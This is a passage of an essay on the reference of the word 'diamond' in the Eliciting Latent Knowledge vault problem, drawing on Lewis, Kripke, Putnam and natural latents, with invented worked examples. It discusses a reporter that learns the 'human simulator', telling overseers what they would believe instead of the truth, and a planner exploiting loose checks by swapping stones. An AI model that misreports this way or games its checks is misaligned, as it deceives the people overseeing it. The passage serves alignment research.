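Lewis could in principle compare any two candidates by their eligibility. He even considered an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, and counted it as eligible, though less so than some other things. We can also rank latents by their error in Wentworth and Lorell's conditions, but only if they are over the same observables. Two latents over different observables may both have an error of zero, and the conditions then give no reason to prefer either.

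However, nobody can write out the definitions that Lewis's ranking requires, whereas we can find an exact natural latent from a small probability table. We start with one value of X₁ and collect every value of X₂ that can occur with it. We then add every value of X₁ that can occur with those, and continue until nothing new turns up. The collected values form one block of the table, and repeating the process with the remaining values gives the other blocks. If X₁ and X₂ are independent within every block, the block's label is the natural latent.

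If each observable has 1,000 possible values, the table has a million entries, which a computer can check easily. But the table for two black-and-white images of a million pixels each has 2^2,000,000 entries, which is too many to check. Noise can also join two blocks by giving an unusual combination even a tiny probability, and then researchers can only look for an approximate latent. They would therefore need a shortcut for a real predictor.

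### Scoring two candidates

This example uses invented numbers to show how a ranking like Lewis's could choose between two candidates. Suppose people watch 100 clips of the vault and label each one "diamond" or "no diamond". The labels could record whether a diamond is in the vault, or whether a person who saw the clip would believe that one is. If nothing deceives the labellers, both candidates fit all 100 labels.

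Suppose the shortest definition of "a diamond is in the vault" has length 20, and the shortest definition of "a person would believe that a diamond is in the vault" has length 60. The real gap would probably be much wider, because defining a belief in terms of physics requires defining something that can have beliefs, such as a brain.

Lewis wanted the interpretation with the best balance of fit and eligibility. A simple way to express this is

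score = fit − *w* × length,

where *w* is the number of matching labels that one unit of length is worth. The diamond scores 100 − 20*w* and the belief scores 100 − 60*w*, so the diamond wins for any *w* above zero. Here naturalness only has to break a tie.

Now suppose that fakes fooled the labellers in three of the 100 cases. "A diamond is in the vault" fits 97 labels, while the belief still fits all 100. The diamond wins only if

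97 − 20*w* > 100 − 60*w*,

which means that 40*w* must be greater than 3, so *w* must exceed 0.075.

| *w* | Score for the diamond | Score for the belief | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 100 | The belief |
| 0.05 | 96 | 97 | The belief |
| 0.075 | 95.5 | 95.5 | Neither |
| 0.1 | 95 | 94 | The diamond |

If naturalness is used only to break ties, it has no effect here, because the belief leads 100 to 97. A reporter chosen this way is the human simulator.

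A very large *w* causes a different mistake. Suppose "something is on the pedestal" has a length of 10, and in ten cases the labellers correctly noticed that the object on the pedestal wasn't a diamond. If this candidate fits the other 90 labels, it scores 90 − 10*w*, which is higher than the diamond's score once *w* exceeds 0.7. To select the diamond, *w* must therefore be between 0.075 and 0.7. Lewis left the trade-off vague, which is harmless if every reasonable value of *w* selects the same candidate, but nobody knows which values are reasonable.

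Collecting more labels of the same quality doesn't help. If 3% of 10,000 labels are wrong, the belief fits 300 more labels than the diamond does, and *w* has to exceed 7.5 for the diamond to win. With *w* fixed at 0.5, the diamond wins with 100 labels and loses with 10,000. Christiano and colleagues make the related point that, in training, a learner that needs fewer examples can generally tolerate a higher error rate.

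The owner could instead try to remove the mistakes, and Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to do this. One is to train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, so that people give no verdict when they are unsure. Another is to look for the few examples that most affect a reporter's answers when the two candidates disagree, and recheck or discard them. If the owner discards the three mistaken cases, both candidates fit the remaining 97, and any *w* above zero is enough again.

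Yudkowsky was less hopeful about this for very powerful systems, because he thought the best possible way to predict the labels would always involve modeling the person who gave them. Christiano and colleagues think errors in the labels are easier to deal with than the tie that remains when every label is correct.

Mistaken labels cause less trouble for a theory of reference than for training. If the labellers would take back the three labels after learning about the fakes, "a diamond is in the vault" fits all 100 of their considered verdicts, while the belief fits only 97. Fit alone is then enough to select the diamond, as Chalmers would expect. But training can use only the labels people actually gave.

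The result also depends on measuring lengths in terms of physics. A predictor that models people already does some of the computation needed to infer their beliefs, and Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter could reuse it. Measured in terms of the predictor's own variables, the belief might have a length of 20 and the diamond 60. The belief would then be the better candidate for every *w* above zero, even with perfect labels. Penalising long reporters is therefore no substitute for Lewis's measure.

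### A belief as a natural latent

The natural latent conditions don't exclude the belief either, because a single belief can explain much of what a person says and does. Suppose the owner answers questions such as whether to renew the insurance and whether to call the police, ten in the morning and ten in the afternoon. She is equally likely to believe that the diamond is there or that it is gone, and she doesn't change her mind during the day. Each answer has a 90% chance of matching her belief, independently of the others.

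Her answers behave exactly like flips of a coin drawn from the bag with a 90% coin and a 10% coin. Given her belief, the morning and afternoon answers are independent, and either batch leaves only about 0.003 bits of uncertainty about that belief. By the theorem on natural latents, any latent that explains the correlation between the two batches must nearly determine what she believes.

Whether the diamond is there can be a natural latent too, but over different observables. Suppose that the possibilities have these invented probabilities:

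| | She believes it is there | She believes it is gone |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there | 0.50 | 0 |
| The diamond is gone | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The next table compares two pairs of observables. The first pair is her morning answers and her afternoon answers, and for simplicity we assume that either batch reveals her belief exactly. The second is a scale under the pedestal and a probe that measures how well the stone conducts heat, and either instrument reveals exactly whether the diamond is there. For each pair, the table gives the uncertainty about each latent that remains after seeing one member.

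| Observables | Whether the diamond is there | Whether she believes it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Morning and afternoon answers | 0.12 bits | 0 bits |
| Scale and heat probe | 0 bits | 0.12 bits |

If the belief and the diamond's presence account for everything else that connects the observables, the diamond's presence is an exact natural latent over the pair of instruments, and the belief is one over the pair of answers. Each leaves about 0.12 bits of the connection unexplained over the other pair. The conditions therefore favour the diamond only after someone has chosen the instruments, instead of the answers, as the observables.

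In the footage used to train the owner's predictor, the result depends on what thieves do. Christiano and colleagues imagine a thief who covers the camera with a fake screen, which later rips. If screens sometimes rip, the early frames don't reveal what someone who watches the whole video will believe, so that belief isn't redundant over the early and late frames. If thieves make screens that never rip, this reason for excluding the belief no longer applies.

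Christiano and colleagues use the same story to propose a way to distinguish the two reporters. The predictor may be able to infer the theft of the diamond before it infers whether the screen will rip. The direct translator can answer at that point, but the human simulator needs the rest of the video first. Training could therefore penalise reporters that rely on variables the predictor computes late.

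They also give a counterexample in which a more careful thief tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor can then predict what a viewer will believe before it can predict whether the theft will happen. A reporter could save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds that the viewer will see nothing wrong, so the penalty may favour the wrong reporter.

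### What the speaker means to talk about

The owner's intentions could exclude the belief. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) describes how Saul Kripke and Putnam convinced many philosophers in the 1970s that words such as "tiger" and "water" can refer to things even when speakers know no description that identifies those things. Kripke argued that many people who use the name "Einstein" know too little about the physicist to single him out, but still refer to him.

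Likewise, the owner doesn't need to know anything about carbon bonds. She may intend "diamond" to name the kind of stone she has, whatever it turns out to be made of. This intention rules out both a stone's appearance and anyone's belief about it as what the word refers to.

Putnam's argument doesn't undermine this answer, because the owner isn't trying to give every word a referent at once. She can use words that already have meanings, such as "stone" and "believe", and Lewis accepted that speakers can use old words to fix the referents of new ones. Speakers can also refer to something very unnatural if they make their choice clear, as Lewis did when he listed the parts of his object made of coffee, ink, sparrow and shoe. The owner could also ask about someone's belief if she wanted to.

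The statements she would take back are one sign of what she intends. If she says "the diamond is there" and then learns about the fake screen, she will say she was wrong. If she had said only "I believe that the diamond is there", she could say that her belief was false but she had reported it correctly. The two statements may have been true in all the same cases so far, but she treats them differently when she discovers a mistake.

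Another way to exclude the belief is to specify which parts of the world the word "diamond" is about. The natural latent is whether the diamond is there if the word is about what scales and heat probes measure, but it is the owner's belief if the word is about what she says during the day. What people count as evidence can help us decide which parts the word is about. An owner in doubt would weigh the stone or call a jeweller rather than reread her earlier answers.

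Wentworth and Lorell leave open how to match words to parts of the world. They had tried to make progress on this in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, which returns to how children learn a word from one or two examples. They suggest that a toddler who hears "cow" has already learned, without words, a lot about the structure of what she sees, so she has fairly few candidates for what the word means.

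A commenter objected that the set of possible meanings could be immense if children and adults expect words to have similar meanings. Suppose Alice is looking for Bob somewhere in the galaxy, and he can send her only a very short message. "The moon" may be enough, because both come from Earth and know that the moon has only one habitable base. A respondent accepted the basic point and narrowed the claim to say that only the set of meanings with a significant initial probability has to be small.

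The difference matters for the vault because a machine with different expectations could choose a different latent from the same examples. For instance, it might start with a high probability that words refer to what people believe.

The same commenter raised a more basic doubt. People may describe the world in terms of objects that anyone can observe because they need to talk to one another. A learner that only has to predict its own perceptions lacks that reason, and might organise its whole model around those perceptions. The owner's predictor is similar, since its task is to predict one camera's footage. The reply was that researchers will probably have to understand concepts that different minds can share before they can understand private ones, and that even an ideal predictor might make little use of private concepts.

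The commenter also argued that leaving out whatever doesn't translate should count as a failure, because the untranslated part may include deception. In the vault, a perfect translation of "diamond" could still leave the owner unaware of a variable that represents a kind of tampering she has no word for.

*Interoperable High Level Structures* reports that the work of matching words to latents was unfinished. Two earlier attempts both used natural latents and dealt mainly with nouns for clusters of similar objects. One used probabilities and the other used description lengths, and they produced "totally different models". Neither gives the owner an agreed procedure for getting from the word "diamond" to the right observables.

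### The stones that remain

Suppose the owner has made clear that she is asking about a stone and not about anyone's belief. "The diamond is in the vault" could still mean that the vault contains this very stone, a stone with exactly the same arrangement of atoms, or some stone with the crystal structure of diamond.

| What is on the pedestal | This very stone | Same arrangement of atoms | Carbon crystal |
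|---|---|---|---|
| The original stone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A perfect replacement | No | Yes | Yes |
| A different diamond | No | No | Yes |
| Glass | No | No | No |

These candidates are far more alike than cats and cherries, or even a diamond and a belief about one. A "yes" in one column guarantees a "yes" in every column to its right. Asking about this very stone is therefore the safe choice for the owner, although she will sometimes get a "no" when she would have been content with a replacement.

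Naturalness does help with one rival that the table leaves out. Suppose someone swaps the original diamond for a perfect copy on Tuesday. The rival is an object made up of the original until Tuesday and the copy from then on. Before Tuesday, this object fits everything the owner has said about "my diamond" as well as the original does. But it switches from one lump of carbon to another, much as "grue" switches from green to blue. This makes it a poor candidate on Lewis's account, so "my diamond" refers to the original stone.

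Naturalness is less useful for choosing among the three candidates in the table. The carbon crystal probably has the shortest definition, since a description of one exact arrangement must also list every flaw. But the owner of a family heirloom may care about this particular stone, and a shorter definition is no reason to think she is asking about something else. Lewis holds that if two candidates do about equally well overall, the word refers equally to both.

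All three may also be natural latents over suitable observables. We can work out the crystal structure from either the stone's hardness or the way it conducts heat, and the pattern of flaws from detailed photographs taken on different days. No measurement of the stone can distinguish the original from a perfect replacement, so evidence of a swap has to come from the vault's history. If a swap always leaves both a record in the door's log and fresh scratches on a hatch, we can detect it from either one. No translation can recover a swap that leaves no trace in anything the predictor models.

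Which differences matter depends on why the owner is asking. If she wants to know whether someone has stolen her grandmother's diamond, only the original counts. To cut glass, she can use any diamond of a suitable shape. If she wants to sell it, a perfect replacement may be good enough, unless the buyer cares where it came from, in which case the next question is about its origin. For the strawberry that an AI made from scratch, Christiano and colleagues would keep asking where each thing came from until they reached a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

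They also discuss which hidden causes an answer may leave out. Suppose a woman asks a friend for a random number, and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain influenced one of his neurons. She had no explanation in mind except chance, so "it was random" is an acceptable answer to why he said it. Now suppose she asks him for the capital of France, and machines that have replaced part of his brain make him say "Paris". It would be plainly wrong to say that he gave this answer because he had learned it at school. The machines matter in the second case because they make her explanation false.

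In the vault example, the reporter therefore need not mention that a few atoms rubbed off the stone's surface, since the owner has no beliefs about individual atoms. But she believes the stone looks the same as yesterday because it has been lying there all night, so the reporter should tell her if it was replaced with a perfect copy. This favours reading "my diamond" as "this very stone" when she asks whether her diamond is safe.

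Counting the cases in which the remaining candidates disagree gives an estimate of how close the translation is to unique. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that over 1,000 nights the original stays in place on 960, and thieves swap it for glass on 30, for another diamond on eight and for a perfect replacement on two. The three candidates give the same answer on 990 nights, so the owner could leave the word as it is and have the reporter tell her about the other ten.

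But those ten nights may become much more common once a planner starts searching for plans that get a "yes". If the reporter checks only for a carbon crystal, a plan that swaps the stone for a cheaper diamond will pass just as well as one that protects it. So before the search begins, the owner has to say that she means this particular stone.
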